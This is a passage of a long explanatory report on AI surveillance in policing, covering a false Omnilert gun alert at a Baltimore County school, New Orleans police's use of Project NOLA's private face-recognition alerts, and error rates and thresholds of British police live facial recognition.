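The alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Under the district's rules, only its Department of School Safety decides whether to notify police, and principals receive alerts "for awareness". Probably not everyone understood this. The district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by going to the resource officer. She later clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central security staff.

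| Party | The alert | The cancellation | Part in calling police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | Forwarded it, by the company's account | Company's system marked the event as resolved | Could have withheld the alert |
| District safety office | Received it | Issued it, with a police official | Only office meant to notify police |
| Principal | Received it by text | Overlooked it until after the stop | No authority under the rules, but contacted the resource officer |
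| Ten police recipients | Received it | Received it, according to Omnilert | One police official joined the review |
| School resource officer | Received a screenshot from the principal, the students allege | No evidence that he saw it | Called the precinct |
| Responding officers | Had the picture, the students' lawyers say | Had not seen it, the students allege | Decided how to approach |

The cancellation went only through the official channel, to the people who had received the original alert. But the alert then spread further through a screenshot and a phone call, which don't change when someone cancels the event. The outdated hot-list entry that led to Amber Newell's second stop in Wisconsin had the same weakness. Some people in the Baltimore County police department had received the cancellation while its officers were driving to the school.

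A shared link could have prevented this if it had opened a page with the alert's current status in large type above the picture. The precinct could also have asked for the alert's number and checked it before sending anyone. That check would have taken seconds, far less than the six minutes between the principal's message and the first officer's arrival.

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends possible weapon alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, told the Banner that principals are not security experts and that sending alerts to fewer people reduces confusion. He also said the district had no false positives, but he described calling parents about children who had played with toy weapons, so he apparently doesn't count toys as errors. Baltimore County has many more students, so a small team might struggle to handle its alerts. Because the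 school wouldn't receive the alerts, nobody there would know to object if the team wrongly cancelled a real one.

### The Inspector General's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after complaints that the system was ineffective and flagged students of colour more than others. It reported in November 2025 that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand as well as to the bag. A user who zoomed in on the image on a phone, as the principal had done, could miss the text message announcing a cancellation.

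The office also found weak training. The district told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live but had no attendance records to prove it. UA.News reports that the Kenwood principal had received no training. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds that the district loses control of the notifications once police are involved, which the office saw as a danger in itself.

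The office recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The app would do most to prevent a repeat, because everyone would see an alert in the same format. Training depends on a principal remembering the rule months later, while reading an alert on a phone and worrying about a gun. The district replied that the findings affirmed its own review, that it would adopt the recommendations, and that it had already retrained administrators and police partners that November.

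The office's finding of no racial bias is harder to accept as final. According to the Banner, the reason for the finding is that the software considers only a moving object and not a person's race or gender. But such software can still make more mistakes about objects held by people with darker skin, for example if few of them appeared in its training pictures. Checking for this would require comparing false alerts among students of different skin tones, adjusting for how often each group appears on camera. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white, which testing the software could not answer.

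### Allen v. Omnilert

The four students sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing the students. No court has ruled on the students' claims.

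The students allege that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent. They allege that the software gave a 90% probability that the object was a gun and that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error. They say the principal then sent the resource officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. They also cite text messages in which the two joked about the incident. They want damages and a court order barring the district from using Omnilert, or a comparable system, until it has proper procedures for verification, cancellation and training.

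One of their lawyers, Lon Engel, goes further in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, accusing the principal of overriding the cancellation and asking whether she had the authority. An override would mean that she knew about the cancellation and sent police anyway. In the Inspector General's account, she never noticed it, a lapse that the phone display made more likely. The distinction matters for both blame and remedy. The Lawyers' Committee recommends requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation, but this would not help if nobody had read the cancellation. Its proposal to log cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system would work in both cases.

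Another of the students' lawyers, Len Kamdang, says that all the officers had photographs of one of the boys holding the crisps. He told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that people had let AI "substitute for their judgment". If he is right about the photographs, the officers could have made one last check. But Omnilert's trained reviewers had already misread the picture, so it might not have reassured an officer in a moving car.

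Before the lawsuit, all three organisations defended their actions. Omnilert said that its involvement ended when the event was marked as resolved and that the system operated as designed. The superintendent at the time said the program had done what it was supposed to do, and the police said officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. These statements could all be accurate, but they leave out the handover in which the cancellation was lost. After the filing, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it was sorry for what the students went through and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district and the police declined to comment on the case to the station. Two days after the filing, TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reported that the district was standing by the system.

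### Why nearly all gun alerts are false

Even a very good detector will mostly raise false alerts if guns are rare enough. Apart from the number of cameras, the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 7,000 cameras each produce one false alert every 1,000 days, which makes seven a day, or 2,555 a year. If two real guns a year are visible to the cameras and the system detects both, only 2 of the 2,557 alerts are genuine, or about 0.08%.

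In general, let N be the number of cameras, f the number of false alerts per camera per day, G the number of guns that come into view each year, and s the share of those guns that the system detects. Then

share of alerts that are genuine = sG / (sG + 365Nf)

This applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. In the example, false alerts would have to fall to two a year, or one per camera every 3,500 years, for half of the alerts to be genuine. A higher alert threshold would usually reduce both f and s.

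A score of 90% can therefore mislead a reader. Suppose the developers had adjusted the scores using pictures, half of which showed guns. A score of 90% would then be nine times as common for guns as for harmless objects. If the cameras see 10,000 harmless objects for every gun, the odds that an object with this score is a gun are 9 to 10,000, or about 0.09%. For the score to give the chance that a student is armed, the software would have to correct it for how rare guns are in schools.

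The real figures fit this pattern, though people have overstated them. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that the Inspector General found 99% of the district's alerts to be false positives. Matthews explains that the actual finding was narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to police. Some of the other alerts involved replica guns or other objects worth checking. Together, these figures mean fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects led to a necessary police call. Engel claims that the county has 12 false positives a day. If that is right, the invented rate of seven a day is somewhat low.

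The reviewers in the example would see a real gun about twice a year, with more than 1,200 false alerts in between. Someone who cancelled every alert without looking would be right 99.9% of the time, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a reviewer. The district needs to know how often its reviewers confirm alerts for harmless objects and how often they cancel alerts for real guns. It could measure the second rate by adding test pictures of guns to the queue, at a point where a confirmation cannot reach the police. Experiments on how people review machine suggestions, which the section on British police covers, suggest that both kinds of error deserve attention.

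Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of false alerts and confirms 95% of real guns. Police would then receive about 27 calls a year, only two of them for real guns. If a second reviewer with the same error rates also had to confirm each alert, false calls would fall to about one every four years, while the share of real guns reported to police would fall from 95% to 90%. This assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, but in practice both may well misjudge the same picture.

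The result is very different if any recipient can call the police alone. With 15 recipients who each believe 1% of false alerts, the chance that at least one believes a given false alert is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%. That would send police to a school about 357 times a year when there was no gun. Adding recipients makes it less likely that everyone overlooks a real gun, but recipients must not be able to send police after the designated reviewers have cancelled an alert. At Kenwood, the second review worked, but the principal became an unplanned third reviewer.

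### A gun the cameras missed and a clarinet they flagged

Nine months before the Kenwood stop, an Omnilert system had failed in the opposite way, raising no alert before a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in the school's cafeteria within 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another before shooting himself. The system was running, but Omnilert told Undark, for the article *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, that the weapon never came into view of a camera running gun detection.

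That wording leaves open whether a camera without gun detection could have seen the weapon. Omnilert has since recommended that schools turn detection on for every eligible camera where feasible. This would help with guns that appear in front of those cameras, but not with a gun that stays in a bag or waistband until the first shot. It would also produce more false alerts. At the invented rate above, going from 7,000 to 9,500 cameras would raise the number of false alerts from 2,555 to about 3,470 a year.

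In May 2026, a student injured at Antioch sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. According to Matthews, the student alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit the system. No court has established these claims either. Even with a clear view of the gun, a review like the one at Kenwood would have taken a minute or two and ended well after the last shot. It could have prevented the shooting only if a camera had captured the gun earlier, though a confirmed alert might still have brought help sooner.

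ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania competitor, also has its own staff check each image before notifying a school or the police. At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, the staff approved an alert for an image of a student carrying a clarinet. The school went into a code red lockdown and police responded (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*). The principal's message asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which put some of the responsibility on the student.

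In Oviedo, the company's reviewers failed to catch that the supposed gun was a clarinet, and the alert set off the lockdown. In Baltimore County, the district did its own second review, which caught Omnilert's error. But another review takes time. Undark reports that such systems are said to take less than five seconds from capturing the image to sending officers. That is fast enough to matter in a shooting like Antioch's, but it gives a reviewer little time to catch a mistake.

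### What the vendors can show

Omnilert's main defence is that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, so the system sends any possible gun to trained people for review. This is a reasonable way to design a detector, as long as a false alert only takes up a reviewer's time. The vendors also present their products as one layer of a school's security. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 guns, but that total includes fake ones. Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman who had called for a review, said officials showed him cases in which Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes. The district published his remarks in a joint statement that gives no details of those cases.

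AI systems have reportedly detected some real guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six. In March 2026, police in Nashville arrested a student after an AI detector found a loaded handgun in his backpack, according to *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026). The detector was probably an entrance scanner, which uses electromagnetic sensors, because an ordinary camera cannot see into a closed bag. The case therefore provides little evidence about systems like those at Kenwood and Antioch.

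There is little independent evidence of how well these systems work. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on visual weapons detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well scientifically but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. Blad notes that no federal agency tracks their use in schools. ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy, and the Florida district, which pays it $250,000, would not disclose whether the system had ever stopped a real threat. After the Kenwood stop, Baltimore County's superintendent rejected calls for a comprehensive evaluation and suggested that her staff already reviewed the system regularly, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*.

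In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with Evolv, which makes entrance scanners, over allegations that it had misrepresented how well they worked. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and required it to let schools leave their contracts early. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing, and only five of the 65 districts that received the offer left their contracts. Lawmakers in Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island have since proposed requiring weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools.

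A district can't learn from experience alone what share of guns its cameras would miss. If two guns come into view each year and the system detects all of them for five years, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same method as the 3/n rule. Staged tests, like the walks past person detectors described earlier, would give an answer much sooner. After warning the police, staff could carry replica guns past the cameras in an empty school, at different distances and in different light. The district could then publish the miss rate for guns in plain view beside its yearly counts of alerts, cancellations, police calls and guns found.

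## A private face recognition network in New Orleans

From early 2023 until April 2025, police officers in New Orleans received face recognition alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a non-profit that had no contract with the city and received no payment from it. A city law restricted police use of face recognition, but Project NOLA ran the software and chose whom to search for. In Baltimore County, the school district at least had a written rule about who could call the police.

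### Cameras, hosts and hot lists

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. Its control room, in a leased office on the University of New Orleans campus, receives video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches. The buildings' owners, called hosts, pay at least $20 a month, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. Much of the group's revenue ($806,724 in 2023) comes from towns elsewhere that have installed its cameras.

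About 200 of the cameras can recognise faces, most of them in and around the French Quarter. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), which revealed the arrangement, reports that Lagarde bought the first batch with an $87,000 bequest from a local woman. The cameras can detect a person about 700 feet away. Staff can enter a name or picture to retrieve every clip of that person from the past 30 days, or search for someone by clothing.

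Project NOLA wrote in 2023 that its database held more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals", and Lagarde says he built it partly from police mug shots. The "hot lists" that set off alerts are much shorter, with about 250 people on them according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans*, an NPR report from December 2025. When a camera finds a match, a computer voice announces it in the control room. Until April 2025, the system also sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. The officers quickly looked the person up, went to the location and tried to make an arrest.

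The app came from Dahua, a Chinese camera maker whose products Congress has banned federal agencies from using. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick told The Washington Post that she had not known who made it, which suggests that nobody senior had vetted the software.

### Who chose the names and who kept the records

Lagarde controls the watchlist. In Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, he explains that he and one other supervisor enter a person's details when the authorities announce that the person is wanted for a felony. City police could not add or remove names or run face searches. French (2025) reports in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* that state and federal agencies send Lagarde special requests.

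He also adds people on his own initiative if they appear to be involved in serious crime. During NPR's visit, the system announced a match from the "Tier Two Hot List", which Lagarde said was for people recently seen with a gun and involved in gang activity. People on this list may not be wanted by any police force. Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer who has obtained thousands of pages of police records, says staff have looked up the associates of apparent gang members on social media and added their pictures. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reports his claim that no process or audit governs the list. Somebody added by mistake would have no obvious way to find out or object.

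The city did not track arrests that followed an alert, and Project NOLA published only selected successes on Facebook. In most of the cases for which police supplied detailed reports, officers had not mentioned a face match. Wollenweber recounts in The Lens' *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* that he asked police for records of particular alerts Project NOLA had publicised, and they replied that they had none. Lagarde says he requires a case number for every face recognition request from law enforcement and plans to publish how many requests he gets from each agency. That would be an improvement, but outsiders would have to trust his count because many public records rules do not apply to private bodies. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, says Project NOLA does not have to share its matches with the defence, even when they could be critical evidence.

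The city had no contract with Project NOLA that covered these gaps. Individual officers downloaded the app and signed up for alerts, Lagarde says in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI*. The police gave Project NOLA permission to put cameras on city property, according to Stanley. But without a contract, the city had no agreed right to inspect the watchlist, test the software or see the alert log, and Project NOLA had no agreed duty to report a false match.

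### What the 2022 ordinance allowed

New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020, shortly after a local news site, The Lens, reported that police had been using it secretly through a state agency. In July 2022, as homicides rose, the city council voted 4–2 to let city police request face recognition searches from the state police when investigating specified violent crimes, according to Governing's *New Orleans City Council Regulates Facial Recognition*.

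Two weeks later, the council unanimously added limits. The ordinance, as titled in New Orleans City Council's *Completed Agenda* (2022), restricts face recognition to "previously committed crimes". It also required police to report quarterly on their requests, the suspects and any arrests. The draft required a judge's approval for each search, but The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the sponsors removed this requirement after judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them.

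The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022) sets out a procedure for applying the ordinance. A detective fills in a form that serves as a sworn statement, naming the crime and certifying that other reasonable means of identification have failed. After a supervisor approves the form and the intelligence unit checks it, the picture goes to a state centre in Baton Rouge, which returns a match only if at least two trained examiners agree. A match is only a lead and cannot justify an arrest by itself. The policy also forbids face recognition "as a surveillance tool". It defines surveillance as observing or analysing the movements, behaviour or actions of identifiable people, a definition that closely fits an alert that a named man is walking down Bourbon Street.

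Investigators complained that this procedure was slow and often found no match. Police records given to the council show that it helped in only one case that led to an arrest between October 2022 and the spring of 2025. An app that identified a suspect and gave his location must have been tempting by comparison.

The safeguards all took effect when an officer made a request. Project NOLA sent its alerts without one, so there was no form to sign, nothing for a supervisor to approve and nothing to enter in the quarterly report. The policy's wording left another gap, because it requires approval before an officer asks "another jurisdiction, the State, or any federal agency" for face recognition, and Project NOLA, a local non-profit, is none of these.

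Council members had reason to foresee the problem. The Lens (2022) reported in February that an early draft would have let police use face recognition for any crime, as long as the city did not own and use the software directly. At the August vote, council member Eugene Green said that even under the 2020 ban, investigators could use information "if it was dropped into their lap". Within months of the vote, Project NOLA was sending such information to investigators' phones.

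### Miss Johnson at her window

Jason Williams, the district attorney, had sponsored the 2020 ban as a council member, but in 2025 he defended the police's use of Project NOLA. He told The Washington Post that a call from Lagarde about a crime is no different from a call by "Miss Johnson looking out of her window". His argument assumes that anyone may watch a public street and tell the police what they see, that Project NOLA does nothing more than that, and that officers who act on the information are not using face recognition themselves.

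The first premise is broadly correct in US law. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, and private people may generally film a public street.

The second is much weaker. Miss Johnson sees one block, and in Williams's example she reports a crime in progress. Project NOLA scans every face that passes about 200 cameras and reports where a listed person is, even if that person is doing nothing wrong at the time. It can also look up where the person went over the past month. Williams could reply that this is only a difference of scale, but courts disagree about whether scale matters. In cases over Flock's plate records, some judges see a month of sightings as more intrusive than any single one.

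A phone theft in 2024 tests the third premise. A detective sent Lagarde stills from the city's cameras and asked for help finding the thief. Lagarde used clothing recognition to find better footage of the man's face, then face recognition to find a possible name. The detective found matching photographs and tattoos on social media and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde added the man to the watchlist, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and alerted police, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft. The police report credited Lagarde with helping to identify him but did not mention face recognition or the alert.

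David Barnes, a police sergeant who oversees legal research, said that the detective had asked only for video of the suspect, not his location, and that Lagarde sometimes overstates his technology's role. Even if he is right, officers who installed the app had asked to be told about future matches, unlike Miss Johnson's neighbours, who do not sign up to receive her calls.

The police department later took an even narrower view of what counts as use when it dismissed Wollenweber's complaint against officers who had sent photographs to Project NOLA. It said the requests were not a "use" of face recognition. But the department has said that it has no face recognition software of its own, and its official procedure also consists of sending a picture to an outside body. If that is not use, the 2022 ordinance regulates almost none of the department's face recognition work.

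Officers who act on the alerts don't thereby turn the whole network into a state activity, as critics claim, because police constantly act on tips without making the callers their agents. Courts generally ask whether the government encouraged or took part in a private search, and whether the private party meant to help the government. Under that test, Project NOLA looks much more like a government agent than Miss Johnson does. Police announcements supplied names for its watchlist, detectives sent it pictures, and officers signed up for its alerts. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that the arrangement looked like a "shell game" with the duty to get a warrant.

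No court appears to have decided the point, but the council doesn't need to wait for a ruling. It could define "use" to include receiving a face match from any source. Williams's argument would still be persuasive for unsolicited calls. If Lagarde recognised a murder suspect, it would be absurd for officers to ignore him. The city could let them respond and require them to log the call, record that it came from a face match, and tell the defence.

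### From the pause to the end of 2026

The Washington Post began requesting records about the alerts in February 2025. In early April, a police captain identified them as a potential problem, and on 8 April Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA to turn them off until she was sure they were lawful. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, the pause at first covered only the police district that includes the French Quarter, and became city-wide a few weeks later. Officers no longer received automatic alerts, but Project NOLA's staff still did, and passed wanted people's locations to the police by phone, text and email.

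The newspaper published its findings in May, the same month that ten men escaped from the city's jail. Project NOLA said its cameras found two of them in the French Quarter less than ten minutes after state police sent the men's details, and that this led to one arrest. Kirkpatrick cited the escape as the reason the technology was critical, and the police asked the council to rewrite the 2022 ordinance.

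Green and another council member, Oliver Thomas, proposed allowing live face recognition in searches for missing people and investigations of 49 crimes, ranging from murder to purse snatching. The proposal would have let the police run the system themselves or hire an outside body such as Project NOLA. It would have barred use of the system for immigration enforcement, but a Louisiana law that took effect on 1 August made it a felony for local officials to refuse formal requests for cooperation from federal immigration agencies. The council postponed its discussion several times before Thomas withdrew the proposal. His spokesperson said it needed further study, including of the new law.

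In September, Project NOLA cut off the police's remote access to its cameras after homicide footage reached a television production company. Lagarde said somebody at City Hall had shared it. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported in December that he had restored live viewing and playback after meeting Kirkpatrick on 4 November. The non-profit could suspend police access for misuse of its video, but the city had no comparable power over the non-profit.

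The automatic face alerts stayed off, but Project NOLA apparently kept using face recognition for the police. Emails that Wollenweber obtained show officers sending Lagarde photographs to locate suspects in November 2025. Stanley presumes this continued into 2026 but acknowledges there is no proof. Lagarde told NPR that Project NOLA keeps track of whom the city police are looking for and sends "unsolicited" tips when its cameras find them.

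At the end of 2026, the 2022 rules apparently still applied, and the council had not decided whether police could accept such tips. In The Lens' *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026), Bruce Reilly, of the advocacy group Voice of the Experienced, complained that nobody had been held accountable for the violations and called for a pause in police surveillance. The same month, New Orleans refused to join a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing (Ludwig, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said "No."*, 2026). That decision did not directly affect Project NOLA, which the city does not fund.

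### Claimed arrests and unknown errors

In Facebook posts, Project NOLA claims a role in at least 34 arrests between early 2023 and spring 2025. Nobody outside the organization can verify the total. Lagarde says he posts only a small fraction of his successful matches, so the real number could be higher, but Barnes's remark about overstatement suggests that Project NOLA exaggerates its role in some posts. At least four of the people arrested faced only non-violent charges, although the ordinance limited face recognition to violent crimes.

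The cameras produce far more matches than arrests. Lagarde says there are hundreds of hits on busy days. If the average were only 100 a day, there would be 73,000 hits in two years, or more than 2,000 for each claimed arrest. Many of these could be correct, because several cameras may spot the same person and Lagarde follows some people whom no police force is trying to arrest. But the gap suggests that the network is used mostly to track people rather than to arrest them.

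There is no confirmed case of a wrongful arrest from a Project NOLA match, but one could easily be missing from the available records. If officers stopped someone because of a false match and released them ten minutes later, the stop would not appear in a list of arrests. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) cites Randal Reid, a Georgia man who spent nearly a week in jail after a false face match linked him to a crime in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. His case shows how serious a false match can be, but the match did not come from Project NOLA and so doesn't indicate how often the network makes such errors.

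Kirkpatrick announced a review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches had been wrong. The department does not appear to have published the results. Tom Bowman, a researcher quoted in Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*, said that neither the police nor Project NOLA had offered credible, independent evidence of accuracy. An auditor would need every alert that staff passed on, its match score and a record of what officers did next. The match threshold and the officers' checks also matter, and British police forces have published much more about both.

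### Three possible owners

The best argument for leaving the network with Project NOLA is that doing so keeps the people who can search for a face separate from the people who can make an arrest. The officers who used Flock to stalk former partners had their own logins and could search whenever they liked. Lagarde refuses to let city police run face searches because he wants "to protect people's privacy". He says he would also refuse to run searches on behalf of immigration agents. Officials who refuse risk punishment under the state law, so a private citizen may be freer to refuse, though the ACLU of Louisiana points out that the agents could subpoena his data.

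Lagarde argues that the hosts oversee him because they can unplug their cameras if he breaks their trust. The hosts do have this power, which cities with vendor-owned Flock cameras often lacked, but each can remove only one or a few cameras, and people walking past cannot remove any. Little else restrains Lagarde. Stanley reports that most of his board members are relatives, and Wollenweber found shared passwords and videos of suspects in online folders that anyone could open.

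Kirkpatrick wants the police to run their own system, because a city "cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". A police department has to answer records requests and can discipline its officers, and voters can remove the politicians in charge of it. The New Orleans Police Department's undated draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would close much of the gap in the 2022 rules. A lieutenant would generally have to approve each use in writing, and outside bodies would need a written agreement. Officers would have to log every request and use, including those made through outside bodies. The draft would also drop the ban on face recognition as a surveillance tool and let police use it to locate people with arrest warrants. Residents would have to trust a department that used face recognition secretly before 2020 and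 left Project NOLA's alerts out of its reports after 2022. An outside auditor with access to the log would make it easier to trust the department.

Civil liberties groups want no one to run such a system. Agaro argues that police who could not follow modest limits should not receive broader powers. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana fears that state or federal agencies would take over whatever the city built, and a city ordinance could not prevent that. Her argument is strong because it holds even if everyone in New Orleans acts in good faith. Without the system, police would miss some arrests like the one after the jail escape, and nobody has published the figures needed to estimate how many.

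If the city only declines to build its own system, Project NOLA's will remain. Whittington said in December 2025 that New Orleans had "defaulted to a private model". Banning city police from accepting face matches would not end the private system's use by police, because Lagarde says he also sends matches to federal agencies and to the state police, who patrol New Orleans themselves. Stopping those matches too would take a law against private face scanning in the street, or state and federal rules for the agencies that receive them.

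## Live facial recognition by British police

In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software immediately compares them with a police watchlist. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that at least 13 British forces have used it. In Britain, written police policies limit who may go on a watchlist, and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) reports its false alerts, whereas Project NOLA in New Orleans chose its own watchlist and did not publish its errors.

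### From authorisation to deletion

The Met's September 2024 policy allows officers to use live facial recognition only to look for people at a crime or missing-person hotspot, to protect critical infrastructure or a threatened public event, or to act on specific intelligence that someone on the watchlist is likely to be at a particular place. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court's judgment on the policy, describes these three uses.

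To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons with 200-metre sides. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they did and the number of days on which they happened, and adjusts for neighbouring hexagons. A hexagon is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for the local police command area.

An officer who wants to scan faces at a crime hotspot fills in a form that names the main types of crime there. An authorising officer then reviews the request and must refuse it if the scan is unlikely to achieve its purpose, if a less intrusive method would do, or if the benefit does not justify the intrusion.

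A deployment's authorised purpose determines who can be on its watchlist. At a crime hotspot, the list can include people suspected of the named types of crime or of any serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders. If police have specific intelligence, they can also list missing people, vulnerable people and victims of serious crime, so an alert doesn't always mean police want to arrest the person. Staff compile a new list no more than 24 hours before each deployment and delete it afterwards. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* reported in May 2026 that the list had about 17,000 people, mainly from custody photographs.

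When someone walks past, the software finds the face in the video and a model converts it into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Developers train such models so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists, even in different light. A common way to compare two templates **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

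Suppose each template has only two numbers. The templates (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The similarity of (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) is 0.6. Real templates contain many more numbers, and a vendor can convert the result to its own scale.

The system compares each passer-by's face with every face on the watchlist and raises an alert if the best score reaches the threshold. If there is no match, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's template and blurs the face on the officers' screens. A longer watchlist makes a false match more likely for each passer-by.

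After an alert, an officer compares the live picture with the one on the watchlist. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, which uses the same terms as the police, calls this step adjudication. An engagement officer, with help from the system's operator if needed, decides whether to approach the person. In Victoria, central London, a Straits Times reporter saw officers briefly question one man after an alert and let him go. He was on the watchlist because of court-imposed restrictions. Half an hour later, they handcuffed another man and took him into custody.

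### Thresholds and two suppliers

The Met uses NeoFace, software from the Japanese company NEC. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, had about 400 volunteers walk past the cameras during five police deployments in London and Cardiff, then replayed the footage against watchlists of different lengths. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that with 10,000 pictures on the watchlist and a threshold of 0.60, the system recognised 89% of listed people who walked past and raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 of the others. Earlier versions had recognised about 72% and raised a false alert for one in 1,000.

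A higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more misses. Against a list of about 178,000 pictures, seven volunteers triggered false alerts at 0.60, one did at 0.62, and none did at 0.64. At 0.58 and below, significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or white ones triggered false alerts. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible. The Metropolitan Police sets 0.60 as its minimum and typically uses 0.64, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

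A test of 400 people can't show that false alerts never happen at a threshold of 0.64. By the 3/n rule, as many as one person in 130 could still trigger a false alert against a watchlist of that length. The risk would be much lower with an ordinary watchlist, which is about a tenth as long.

Essex Police use different software, Corsight's Apollo 4, which has a different threshold scale. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested it on the same 2022 footage. At a threshold of 55 and with 18,000 pictures on the list, it also recognised 89% of listed people, and it raised a false alert for about one in 5,700 people not on the list. At a threshold of 50, false alert rates differed significantly between ethnic and gender groups, and the rate for the worst-affected group was more than one per 1,000 people.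 The College of Policing suggests staying below that rate in most deployments.

Each model produces its own templates and scores, so Corsight's settings are not comparable with NeoFace's. Essex's 55 on Corsight therefore doesn't correspond to 0.55 on NeoFace, which would be laxer than any setting the laboratory had recommended to the Met. The false alert rate grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. With 18,000 pictures, NeoFace at 0.60 would therefore raise a false alert for about one person in 3,300, more often than Corsight at 55. These rates come from seven volunteers for one system and three for the other, so the difference may be due to chance.

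Results vary by location, even with the same software and threshold. When Cambridge University researchers tested the Essex system at a threshold of 55, it correctly identified just over half of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The researchers also found it significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. This appears to concern correct identifications, which would mean the system was more likely to miss a wanted white man than a wanted Black man. A higher threshold might reduce false alerts without correcting that imbalance.

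Essex had paused its deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. In a February 2026 equality assessment, Essex Police (2026) listed its evidence, including the Cambridge tests and an American government study that the supplier had provided during procurement. The force resumed scanning in April. Corsight has since reported 57 arrests and no false matches in 353,000 scans. If that count is complete, the actual rate of false alerts is probably below one in 118,000.

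### How often the alerts are wrong

In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests after alerts. It recorded 10 false alerts, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. A later Met statement gives 12 false alerts for "last year", probably the calendar year.

Ten false alerts among three million faces means the system wrongly flags about one passer-by in 300,000. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. South East Londoner reports that this share was 0.56% in 2025, or about one in 180, down from 87.5% in 2020. One in 300,000 and one in 180 both indicate a very accurate system, but the first makes errors look more than 1,000 times rarer.

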